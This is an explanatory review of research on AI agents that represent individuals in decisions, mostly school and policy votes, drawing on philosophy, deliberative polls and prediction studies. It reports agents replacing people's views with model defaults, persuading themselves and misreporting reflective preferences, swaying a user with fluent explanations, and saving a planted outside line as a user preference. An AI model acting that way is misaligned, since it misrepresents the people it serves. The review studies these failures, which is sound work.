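Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible. *Against utilitarianism* points out that Sobel's argument assumes the adviser must never err, and that dropping this assumption rescues most of the candidates. People compare ice cream flavours well enough without perfect precision. A commenter on the post suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable.

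These replies are fairly convincing for an agent that votes on lessons, because it can be useful without comparing whole lives. It could also follow the commenter's suggestion by simulating several informed versions of Ruth and abstaining when they disagree. The objection is stronger for decisions that change people, such as whether Ruth should retrain or Marta should send Leo to boarding school.

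### Advice from a stranger

Rosati also asks why Ruth should listen to her adviser. Norlin describes someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if the person herself has none, the adviser's concern for them may not move her. Similarly, if someone hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it gives her no reason to order chocolate pie.

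Carlsmith imagines a more extreme stranger called "Galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. He suspects full information would require something like that. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines like mirrors, and he can't explain its appeal except to say that it is a bit like happiness. The ordinary Joe would prefer a field of happy puppies, which Galaxy Joe tells him would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith isn't sure there is any fact about which of them is right.

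Less clever persuasion can raise the same problem. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether his ideal self would have read it. Ruth's equivalent might be a charismatic lecture that turns her against project work. Her agreement alone wouldn't show whether she had learned something or been swayed by good rhetoric.

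Railton's extra step answers part of the objection, since the adviser only has to want things for Ruth, not share her tastes. Shemmer narrows the account further by arguing that what a person's informed self could reasonably want them to want depends on what it could reliably convey to them, which would rule out advice like Galaxy Joe's. This fits with Norlin's suggestion that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing.

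Another difficulty, Rosati claims, is that full-information accounts can't properly handle the question of what sort of person to become, because they identify a person with her current motivations, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that personal ideals can count as part of those motivations. On his view, Ruth's wish to be a better planner is already among the motivations of the Ruth being advised.

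This reply is good but incomplete, because people also choose their ideals. Rosati, in the online interview series *Featured Philosop-her*, describes reasons to make certain things part of one's good, by taking up some ends rather than others or becoming a certain sort of person. Carlsmith similarly concludes that hypothetical selves can't tell you what to value unless you let them. Suppose Ruth decides in the spring to build her teaching around projects. If her agent had correctly predicted this in the autumn and started voting for it, the agent would have acted on a decision she had not made yet.

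### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied the idea of informed desire to what a superintelligence should do for humanity. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known. A helper could tell Fred where the diamond is, let him look in both boxes, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond to box A. All of these could get Fred his diamond, but only the first two let him correct his own decision.

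Yudkowsky proposed that an AI acting for humanity as a whole should do what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He called this our "coherent extrapolated volition". It is extrapolated because the AI works it out from what people are like now, and coherent because the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. The extrapolation also takes into account people's wishes to be better. If Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

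He also offered three rough measures of how far to trust such an extrapolation, and they suit a teacher's agent well. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The vote for a ready-made project is a short distance from Ruth, because she would agree as soon as she heard the reason. She might need a year of reading before she accepted a vote to give up drills altogether. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself, as when Ruth would resent the work in a week with a project and feel guilty in a week without one.

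Yudkowsky thought a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because humans are too bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that, with recognised exceptions such as parents and children. Yudkowsky did not apply the same limit to a superintelligence. But an agent that knows Ruth from a form and twenty lessons has the human helper's weaknesses, so the same limit seems right for it.

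Even his superintelligence would need less certainty to prevent something people would regret than to push them towards something they couldn't understand. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, an AI early in its development was supposed to stop guessing, and it might call a programmer. Ruth's agent has a better option when it can't tell what she would want, because it can ask her.

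According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it. He thought he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a nice place to live. The two main problems, according to the wiki, are that the scheme would be enormously difficult to build and that human values might not converge. An agent for one teacher doesn't need humanity's values to converge, but it does need some way of knowing what she would think if she thought harder. There is evidence on how well models can work that out.

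### When people actually reflect

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, let researchers observe people reflecting instead of imagining what they would conclude. Organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, the result shows what a better-informed public would think rather than what the public thinks now, and only about the options the organisers put forward. So the polls also idealise people, but the participants do the thinking themselves.

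People often change their views after discussing an issue. *DeliberationBench* (2026) summarises research by Fishkin and others in which substantial net changes in average opinion were not uncommon and participants became measurably more knowledgeable. Discussion could also reduce polarisation, at least on complex policy questions rather than symbolic ones tied to identity. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites a study of 65 people in eight groups in which hearing personal experiences significantly affected opinion change. It also cites evidence that statements backed by reasons change more minds. To predict what Ruth would conclude after a staff discussion, a model might therefore have to predict what her colleagues would tell her about their own classrooms.

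Sometimes deliberation hardly changes a group's average opinion. In 2017, participants in a South Korean deliberative poll considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. At the start, 57.0% of those who chose a side favoured resuming. The share was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. These figures don't show how many individuals changed their minds, since people moving in opposite directions would cancel out. That is a serious gap for anyone building a personal agent, because the agent has to correctly predict how one person's views would change.

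In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could reproduce the poll. For each of six models, they built 498 agents from the records of real respondents. The agents answered the survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, answered again, and then debated in groups of six for three rounds.

The agents went wrong at every stage. Before reading anything, between 29% and 89% of them favoured resuming construction, depending on the model. The summaries lowered support in five of the six models, by up to 28 percentage points, whereas the real panel's support rose slightly after it studied its own materials. The debates then shifted support by up to 18 points, and all six models ended with a majority for halting it. Agents that wrote without seeing anyone else's contributions finished within 9 points of those that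 debated.

An agent asked to "reflect" for Ruth would also work by writing out reasons and reading them back. Jang and colleagues showed the agents an argument against their current position and varied whom they named as its source. When they attributed the argument to the agent itself, on its previous turn, 81% to 93% switched sides. They don't know why. But if the effect carries over to reflection, an agent could persuade itself of a view and then report that Ruth would have reached it.

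The experiment was hard for the models because each agent knew only the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, and had three short rounds in place of three days with experts and moderators. Agents with richer profiles might do better. But these agents got the result wrong even though their discussions were plausible and reasoned, so a thoughtful explanation from Ruth's agent would be weak evidence that it had correctly predicted what she would want on reflection.

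### Delegates and trustees with the same voters

An agent can also estimate what would be good for a person, rather than what they would conclude on reflection. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues at MIT (2025) compared this approach with predicting the person's vote. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 American voters with detailed biographies. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on their behalf.

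As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As trustees, they estimated how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version the model gave scores for six five-year periods, and in another it gave one short-term and one long-term score. The researchers combined the scores with varying weights on the future, and the higher total decided the vote. They also recorded each model's default, which was the position it took when it had no information about any voter.

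On the contested policies, such as raising immigration or the minimum wage, trustees that gave heavy weight to the long term agreed with the model's default more often than delegates did.

| Model | Delegate votes that matched the default | Trustee votes that matched the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

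On immigration, for example, support averaged 59% among the delegates and 92% among the trustees. The models' own default was to favour more immigration.

The other policies concerned five topics on which experts broadly agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, water fluoridation and vaccination. On these topics, the trustees generally moved towards the experts' views. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the experts less on average, mainly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food depended on the wording.

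Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off in which trustees move votes towards expert opinion on settled questions but towards the model's biases on unsettled ones. But every model's default already matched the experts on the settled questions, so the trustees moved votes towards the model's default in both cases. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning about a voter's interests improves the vote or just replaces the voter's view with a default that happens to be right. Testing policies on which the default contradicts the experts would distinguish the two explanations.

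The change also shifted votes most for the people whose predicted votes had been furthest from the model's default view. On contested policies, agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% for Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

Ruth's lessons show how the weighting can do this. Suppose her agent gives the drill a short-term score of 60 and a long-term score of 55, and gives the project 30 and 80. If the long term counts for a fifth of the total, the drill wins 59 to 40. If it counts for four-fifths, the project wins 70 to 56. Now suppose the model is biased toward projects, and the project's long-term score should have been 60. With the same four-fifths weighting, the project would get 54 and lose to the drill's 56. The more the long term counts,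 the more the vote depends on a number that Ruth never gave and that nobody can check for years.

No real voter took part in the study, so it could not show whether the delegates predicted anyone correctly or the trustees served anyone's interests. The models estimated those interests themselves, and they estimated welfare rather than what voters would want on reflection. A well-informed voter might support a tax she thinks is fair even though it leaves her worse off, and a trustee maximising her welfare would vote against it. Long-term scores are easier to check in education than in national politics. A school can find out within a year whether Ruth's students remember more from projects, so it could correct at least some of its agents' scores.

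### Tests with real people

Researchers have started to involve the people such agents would represent. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants helped to develop agents that could make decisions about household energy. The interviewer sent the participants their agents' descriptions, which they could edit or delete, and planned to compare the agents' survey answers with their own, which would test each agent as a delegate. The paper's subtitle includes the warning that "participation may drive overtrust". This is a problem for any design that relies on Ruth to approve her idealised self, since having helped to make it may lead her to approve it.

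The survey in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asks people how important it is that an agent changes its mind only when the person it represents would, and how excited they are about a representative that could argue for their position better than they could. Ruth could reasonably want both. Her agent could find better reasons for the lesson she wants, or tell her about a ready-made project she hadn't heard of, but keep to her conclusion until she changed it. For now, the best way to use a model's guesses about considered preferences seems to be for the agent to vote for what she has said, subject to any conditions she has attached, and ask her when it expects she would think differently on reflection.

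A school could test whether an agent should have more freedom than that. It would record Ruth's answers on a sample of lessons, along with the agent's predictions of what she would say after reflection. It would then give her the relevant evidence, a few ready-made projects to try and a free afternoon to think about them. Afterward, it would ask her again. Other teachers would answer twice without any of this, to show how much people's answers change anyway. The agent's predictions would have to match Ruth's second answers more closely than her first answers do, especially on the lessons where she changed her mind.

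## How well can a model predict what a particular person thinks?

Before an agent can work out what Ruth would want on reflection, it has to know what she thinks now. A model can get the opinions of a group right and still be wrong about many of its members. If 60 of the 100 parents at Leo's school would choose the project and 40 the worksheet, a program that assigned 60 project votes and 40 worksheet votes at random would get the overall split right but match only about 52 of the parents. A program that predicted the project for everyone would match 60 parents, but it would wrongly report that all 100 agreed.

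*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that predicted groups' survey answers accurately without learning from any interviews or individual records. On questions it had not seen, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% for a forecast that used the national figure. A pollster might need only that distribution, but Marta's agent has to predict which answers are hers.

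### What the accuracy scores mean

Studies of individuals compare each prediction with the person's own answer. When people choose between categories, the score is the share of exact matches. For rating scales, researchers often use

accuracy = 1 − (average error ÷ range of the scale).

If Marta gives a lesson a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her agent predicts 6, the error is 1, the range is 6, and the score is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

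This measure can give a high score to an agent that has no information about the people it represents. Suppose parents' answers are spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 5, and an agent always guesses 3. Its errors are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, which average 1.2. The scale's range is 4, so the agent scores 1 − 1.2/4 = 0.70. Even random guesses would score 0.60 on average. Always guessing 3 scores higher when people mostly agree. If a fifth of parents answer 2, a fifth answer 4 and the rest answer 3, it scores 0.90. An accuracy figure means little without the score that uninformed guessing would get on the same questions.

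Correlation across people measures whether the agent gives higher answers for the people who gave higher answers themselves. It runs from −1 to 1, and an agent that gives the same answer for everyone gets 0. Suppose Ruth rates her control over her lessons at 2 and a colleague rates his at 4. Predictions of 3 and 3 are each wrong by one point, and so are predictions of 3 and 5, but the second pair puts the two teachers in the right order. That would help a head teacher decide whom to talk to first. It would help less if Ruth's agent had to vote yes or no depending on whether her rating was above 2.5.

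Some studies report the correlation across questions for one person, which is usually much higher than the correlation across people for one question. Suppose parents on average rate safe playgrounds 5, homework 3 and Sunday lessons 1, while Marta rates them 5, 2 and 1. If an agent predicted the average answers for every parent, its answers would have a correlation of 0.96 with Marta's, because nearly everyone prefers playgrounds to Sunday lessons.

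People also contradict themselves, so researchers often repeat the questions a couple of weeks later and treat the rate at which people match their own earlier answers as a ceiling on the model's accuracy. But a model can in principle exceed that rate. If Marta would say "project" four times out of five, two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but an agent that always says "project" will match 80% of her answers.

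### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (first released in 2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories, families, work and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

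The 2024 version became known for the figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, this means that the agents predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them when asked again, not that the agents got 85% of the answers right. On the same measure, agents that knew only people's demographics scored about 70%, so the interview added roughly 15 points.

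Park and colleagues have since rerun the agents with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often different agents matched people's answers to 150 core questions from the survey. Random guessing would match 35%.

| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
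| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these agents was 92% as accurate as the participants' own repeated answers. But giving everyone the most common answer, which takes no knowledge of the individual, was 75% as accurate. A more informative measure is how much each method closed the 20-point accuracy gap between the most common answer and people's own repeated answers. The best agent closed about two-thirds of that gap, while demographics closed about one-twentieth.

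The paragraphs people wrote about their own background and personality hardly helped the model predict what they think, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to build an agent from a sign-up form. Marta's one-line profile contains even less information.

A school might not need two hours of each parent's time, though. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This may overstate the accuracy a 24-minute interview would give, because the remaining 20% of a two-hour transcript probably covers more subjects.

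The researchers had removed survey questions that nearly duplicated the interview, but the transcripts still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Someone who mentions studying full time, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. The richer profiles also made the agents' answers more specific to the person. Agents built from demographics agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time. Agents given the interview and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with that model 64% of the time.

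The extra information about each person did not help agents predict what people did with money. In the economic games, the best-informed agents were wrong by 0.29 of the scale on average, slightly worse than agents with only demographics (0.27) or the sample average (0.28). People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. An agent that can describe Marta's views on fairness may therefore misjudge how she would act on them when she has something to lose.

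Three of the researchers founded a company that sells this kind of simulation, although they collected the data before founding it. In their paper, a conventional statistical program that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions scored 72.6%, about the same as the best of these agents. A smaller language model trained on such answers, along with interviews and surveys, reached 75.2%. A school could copy that approach for questions it asks every year, but not for a lesson nobody has seen before.

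### Nineteen studies with new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict people's responses. A digital twin is a language model given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Each twin in this research had its person's answers to over 500 earlier questions, covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and demographics. The researchers then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They registered the 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not select favourable ones afterwards.

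| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Fourteen demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model five hundred of a person's answers raised its accuracy to 0.748, only 0.014 higher than with no information about the person. The advantage over using only demographics was too small to rule out chance. These digital twins were noticeably better at ranking people, but their correlation of 0.20 is still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 did best overall.

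One of the five distortions the paper describes is that the twins were not individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person (a difference of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own (0.252). The twins also stereotyped people, since their answers were closer still to those of a model that knew only the person's demographics (0.132). They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious habits.

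The remaining two distortions concern what the twins said. They leaned towards certain views, for example expressing more trust in other people and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than their humans did. The leaning towards algorithms could be a problem if schools used such agents to decide how much software children should use. The twins' answers were also too rational, drawing on facts their humans didn't know and avoiding mistakes their humans made.

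The models are only part of the problem. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional program on the full profiles of up to 650 people and their real answers to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29. So a better model might not help much unless the profiles also include better questions.

By contrast, Park and colleagues' richer profiles added 12 points over demographics. Their newer model and different scoring may each explain part of the difference. But their agents also gained nothing from richer profiles in the economic games, which suggests that much depends on how closely the profile relates to the question. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would be little use for predicting how someone exercises.

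*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found something similar with newer models. The models predicted people's answers to a personality test nearly as well from the most relevant items in each person's profile as from the whole profile. If this carries over to schools, Marta's agent would predict her views better from her answers to twenty questions about lessons than from her life story.

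Zhang and Ma also tested twins from several models on 17 tasks, using the same set of people as Peng and colleagues. Accuracy was between 67.8% and 72.0%, depending on the model. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no better than random. The correlations across questions were much higher, as in the playground example. The twins also tended to guess too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. Any cautious guessing has this effect, but it means a twin's errors are largest for people with unusual views.

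In one task, about a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse, but only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins from five of the models did, depending on the model. If parents at a school were like the people in earlier studies, at least 79% of those who would refuse would have an agent that accepted, even with the best of those five models. The school would wrongly conclude that nearly all parents accepted the vaccine.

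### Predicting votes in Brazil

A stakeholder agent mostly chooses between options, so an experiment on policy choices is closer to its job than a personality test is. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers picked the policy they preferred from pairs drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on half of the volunteers to predict the other half's choices from their demographics and political leaning.

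The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models usually beat a rule that assumes people always back their own candidate's policies. When both policies came from the same candidate, so that the rule could not choose between them, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

These are good results for profiles with so little detail, but they are not evidence of personal representation. The models were in effect role agents, since two left-wing women of the same age and education in the same city would get identical predictions, however much they disagreed. The models were also tested on new volunteers but familiar policies, so they could score well by learning which policies were popular with nearly everyone. A rule that always picked the more popular policy would have been a stronger baseline than the party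 rule, which did not take popularity into account.

All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Some predictions changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies, and in some cases the model gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time. A parent would be right to object to an agent whose vote depended on which option the school listed first.

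The group results were more impressive. With choices from 5% of the volunteers, the researchers could explain about 30% of the variation in how popular the 67 policies were across the whole group. Adding the model's predictions for more people raised this to about 75%. A school with a low response rate to its parent survey might find that very useful. But Gudiño-Rosero (2026), whose thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* includes the study, says that an agent must represent a citizen accurately enough before it can extend their participation, and better group estimates do not achieve that.

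### Asking people whether the model got them right

Another way to test an agent is to show people its account of them. For *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat casually with a bot over several weeks, sending it an average of 159 messages each. A model then used each person's chats to fill in a questionnaire about their values that they had also filled in themselves.

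Across 19 values, the model's score matched the person's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Two scores chosen at random would match 17% of the time and be within a point 44% of the time. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Yet 13 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

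The model also answered questions in each participant's voice, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants then rated how much the answers sounded like them. Answers based on their own chats scored between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 6, depending on the kind of question, while answers based on randomly chosen values scored between 3.4 and 3.7. Participants could tell the difference, although randomly chosen values expressed in a friendly tone still seemed a little like them.

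One participant's experience shows why a person's approval of a model's answer is an unreliable test of its accuracy. He rated national security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. When he read the model's explanation that he didn't really think about the subject, he agreed. Yun and colleagues warn that the model wrongly took his silence to mean he didn't care, and that its fluent explanation made him doubt his own answer.

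Agents may be especially prone to this kind of error with parents, because parents tend to talk about what worries them. If Leo reads every night without being told to, Marta has no reason to bring up reading. An agent that learned from her messages could infer that she cares a lot about screens and very little about books.

### Do relatives do any better?

In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates separately answered questions about treatment in hypothetical medical situations. The surrogates predicted what the patient wanted 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

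The agent's 72.8% on the social survey can't be compared directly with relatives' accuracy in predicting a patient's treatment choices, so it doesn't show that the agent knows people better than their relatives do. Guessing whether a patient would accept or refuse a treatment is right half the time, while guessing on the survey is right 35% of the time. The two scores also involve different people and topics. A fair comparison would ask Marta's sister and Marta's agent to predict her votes on the same twenty lessons.

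The review does set a realistic standard, because it shows that love and long acquaintance don't guarantee good predictions.

### What surveys leave unknown about schools

None of these experiments had an agent vote for an actual parent, teacher or student on a decision at school. Simulated students are no substitute, because a program that makes the same mistakes with fractions as Leo would not show which lesson he would choose. The closest results come from surveys of adults, and they leave out much of what makes Marta's votes hard to predict. An agent could correctly predict that she would tell a survey that children spend too much time on screens, but it would still have to predict whether she would count a video call about rainfall as screen time. Her answer might also depend on facts about Leo that no profile contains, such as whether he slept badly or has just fallen out with a friend.

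Surveys also give every question the same weight, although some lessons matter far more to a parent than others. The usual check on consistency covers only two weeks, but Marta wrote her rule when Leo was twelve, and by the time he is fourteen she may want something quite different for him.

Schools would also need to know whether an agent's confidence in a prediction indicates how likely it is to be right. Park and colleagues asked their agents for the probability of each possible answer for 200 of the participants, which could help show this. Imagine two agents that each predict 15 of Marta's 20 votes correctly. One has high confidence in ten predictions, all of them correct, and low confidence in the other ten. If it asked Marta about those ten, it would never misstate her votes. The other is equally confident in all twenty, so Marta would have to check every vote to find the five mistakes.

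## Why might an agent's statements differ from the views of the person behind it?

Two agents can each get five of Marta's twenty votes wrong for different reasons. One may have misapplied her rule about screens, while the other had no relevant rule and voted as it thought most parents would. Storing her reason for the rule would help only the first agent.

Both agents act on a stand-in for what Marta wants. The table lists five stand-ins and how each can go wrong.

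| What the agent goes by | How it can misstate someone |
|---|---|
| A rule without its reason | Marta's agent rejects the rainfall project because it uses a screen |
| The model's default | Ruth has never mentioned study groups, so her agent forms them the way the model usually does |
| A group average | A churchgoing father's agent opposes sex education because it expects churchgoers to |
| Answers that an interviewer shaped | Marta says she worries about homework because the interviewer asked how much she worries |
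| The highest of several predictions | The agent picks a lesson whose appeal to Marta it has overestimated |

### A rule without its reason

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that serves some background justification but may not fit it in every case. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and under-inclusive because it doesn't exclude bears or pigs. Marta's rule has both faults. It blocks the rainfall project, but because it covers only screens, it would let Leo spend every afternoon alone indoors with worksheets.

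Schauer distinguishes between a decision-maker who drops a rule whenever it conflicts with its justification and one who follows it even when the result is wrong. Following it can be sensible, because rules also settle who has the power to decide. Marta might want her agent to follow her rule literally because she doesn't trust software to judge which screens are good for Leo. But that should be her choice, and an agent that doesn't know why she made the rule can't offer her that choice.

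Models seem able to use a rule's purpose when they know it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments in which a rule's wording and purpose can conflict, as when someone walks in wearing brand-new shoes despite a no-shoes rule meant to keep out dirt. People consider both wording and purpose, and earlier studies found that models' judgements correlated very highly with theirs. So the missing reason in Marta's profile may do more harm than any weakness in the model's reasoning.

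Even so, models often apply a stored preference where the situation calls for something else. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's stored preference and request were the same in both situations, but the preference should have guided the answer in only one. In one pair, the user refuses any coffee except single-origin brewed by hand, and asks what to buy at a market stall. The user can afford that coffee in one situation, but in the other has only enough wristband credit for coffee from the urn. When Claude Opus 5 chose from four prepared replies, it picked the urn coffee for the user with little credit. When it wrote its own answer, it told that user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

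When the models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and answered both appropriately in only 4% to 18%, excluding answers that hedged by covering both possibilities. When they chose from prepared replies, they got both situations right in 24% to 66% of pairs. Voting is more like choosing a reply than writing one, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to a stakeholder agent, but even the best model failed on about a third of the pairs. Telling the models to consider whether a preference applies, and not just whether it is true, reduced Claude Opus 5's misuse of preferences in the multiple-choice test from 11.5% to 3.6%, but changed the models' written answers less.

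Models have trouble with under-inclusive rules too. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026), models did worse on preferences that users had not stated than on those they had, though both followed from the same reasons. Marta's agent could therefore block the rainfall project but never object to a fortnight of solitary worksheets.

A stored preference can also affect decisions that nobody had in mind. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), preferences such as "keep it brief" led assistants to leave out information that users needed for later decisions, mostly without any sign that something was missing. When the researchers planted a line in outside material, two of the five models saved it as the user's own preference every time. An agent that read the school's newsletters for Marta could store the school's preferences as hers.

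*Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* suggests that software could store family rules along with who proposed them, what they cover and when to reconsider them. A review date would help Marta replace a rule that Leo had outgrown. But for the rainfall project, her agent would need a sentence explaining why she wrote the rule.

### Gaps in the profile

When Marta's rules don't cover a decision, her agent will probably use the model's default. Defaults can push trustee agents towards the model's politics, and they also affect tasks that don't look political.

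*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) compared how 100 American adults and six models available in 2024 completed 30 ordinary tasks. Each model did every task 100 times. On 21 of the tasks, all six models' choices differed significantly from people's.

In one task, people and six AI models had to divide ten students into two study groups for a maths class, using midterm scores. People generally mixed strong and weak students, so the two groups' average scores differed by only 6.2 points. GPT-4o did much the same, with a difference of 4.6 points. The other five models usually put the high scorers together, which produced differences of 17 to 28 points. Teachers disagree strongly about grouping students by ability. If Ruth asked her agent to organise study groups, it might group her class by ability when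 she hadn't chosen to.

A default that matches the majority can still misrepresent people. In another task, all six models always paid $15 for a battery from a shop that protects customers' data, instead of $12.50 for one from a shop that sells their data. Seventy percent of the people made the same choice, so an agent that followed this default would have chosen wrongly for the other 30%. Copying the population's proportions wouldn't help either. Arunasalam and colleagues say that if 60% of people would choose the greener product, an assistant should adapt to what its own user does rather than choose that product 60% of the time.

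The models also differed significantly from one another on 27 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, always paid $5 extra to buy a fruit basket from a farmers' market, while each of the other five did so at most 5% of the time. If a supplier moved its agents to a different model, Ruth's votes could change even though her views hadn't.

These models are two years old, and their successors may have different defaults. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may be more willing to pay for privacy or local fruit in a survey than in a shop. But the basic problem would remain with any model, because no single default can match the views of people who disagree with each other.

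An agent could avoid many of these mistakes by asking, but the models in the study rarely did. Guessing someone's preferences can be worse than not personalising. *PrefDisco* (2025) tested 21 models and found that 29% of simple attempts to personalise an answer produced one that suited the user less than a generic answer.

### Habermolt

Habermolt is a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of real users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site's 159 agents had contributed to 140 deliberations.

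An agent on the site interviews its user and saves what it judges worth keeping in a memory, a text document that it uses for every topic. If the user sends it to a particular deliberation, it interviews them about that topic before writing an opinion. It can also look through the open deliberations by itself, at intervals the user chooses, join those for which it judges its memory sufficient, and write an opinion without contacting the user. It then ranks the statements that agents have proposed as the group's shared position, and may propose one of its own. Users can edit anything their agent writes, though few do. Some users connect agents that they host elsewhere.

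Low and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how similar the opinions in each deliberation were. This measure compares numerical representations of two texts and is higher when the texts are more alike.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| On an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

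In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without their users began with "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues say that almost all of these agents had substantial memories, but they counted any memory longer than 200 characters as substantial, which is only two or three sentences.

Opinions from agents hosted elsewhere were just as alike as those from Habermolt's own agents, though the outside agents presumably use a wider range of models. This suggests that the similarity didn't come from the particular model Habermolt runs. Opinions from agents with more in memory were slightly more similar to the others (a correlation of 0.15). Low and colleagues suspect that agents were giving the model's view of a topic in place of the user's. This would fit the evidence that a few relevant answers can predict a person nearly as well as a full profile, since an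 agent's memory could hold pages of notes about Ruth's life without including her views on study groups.

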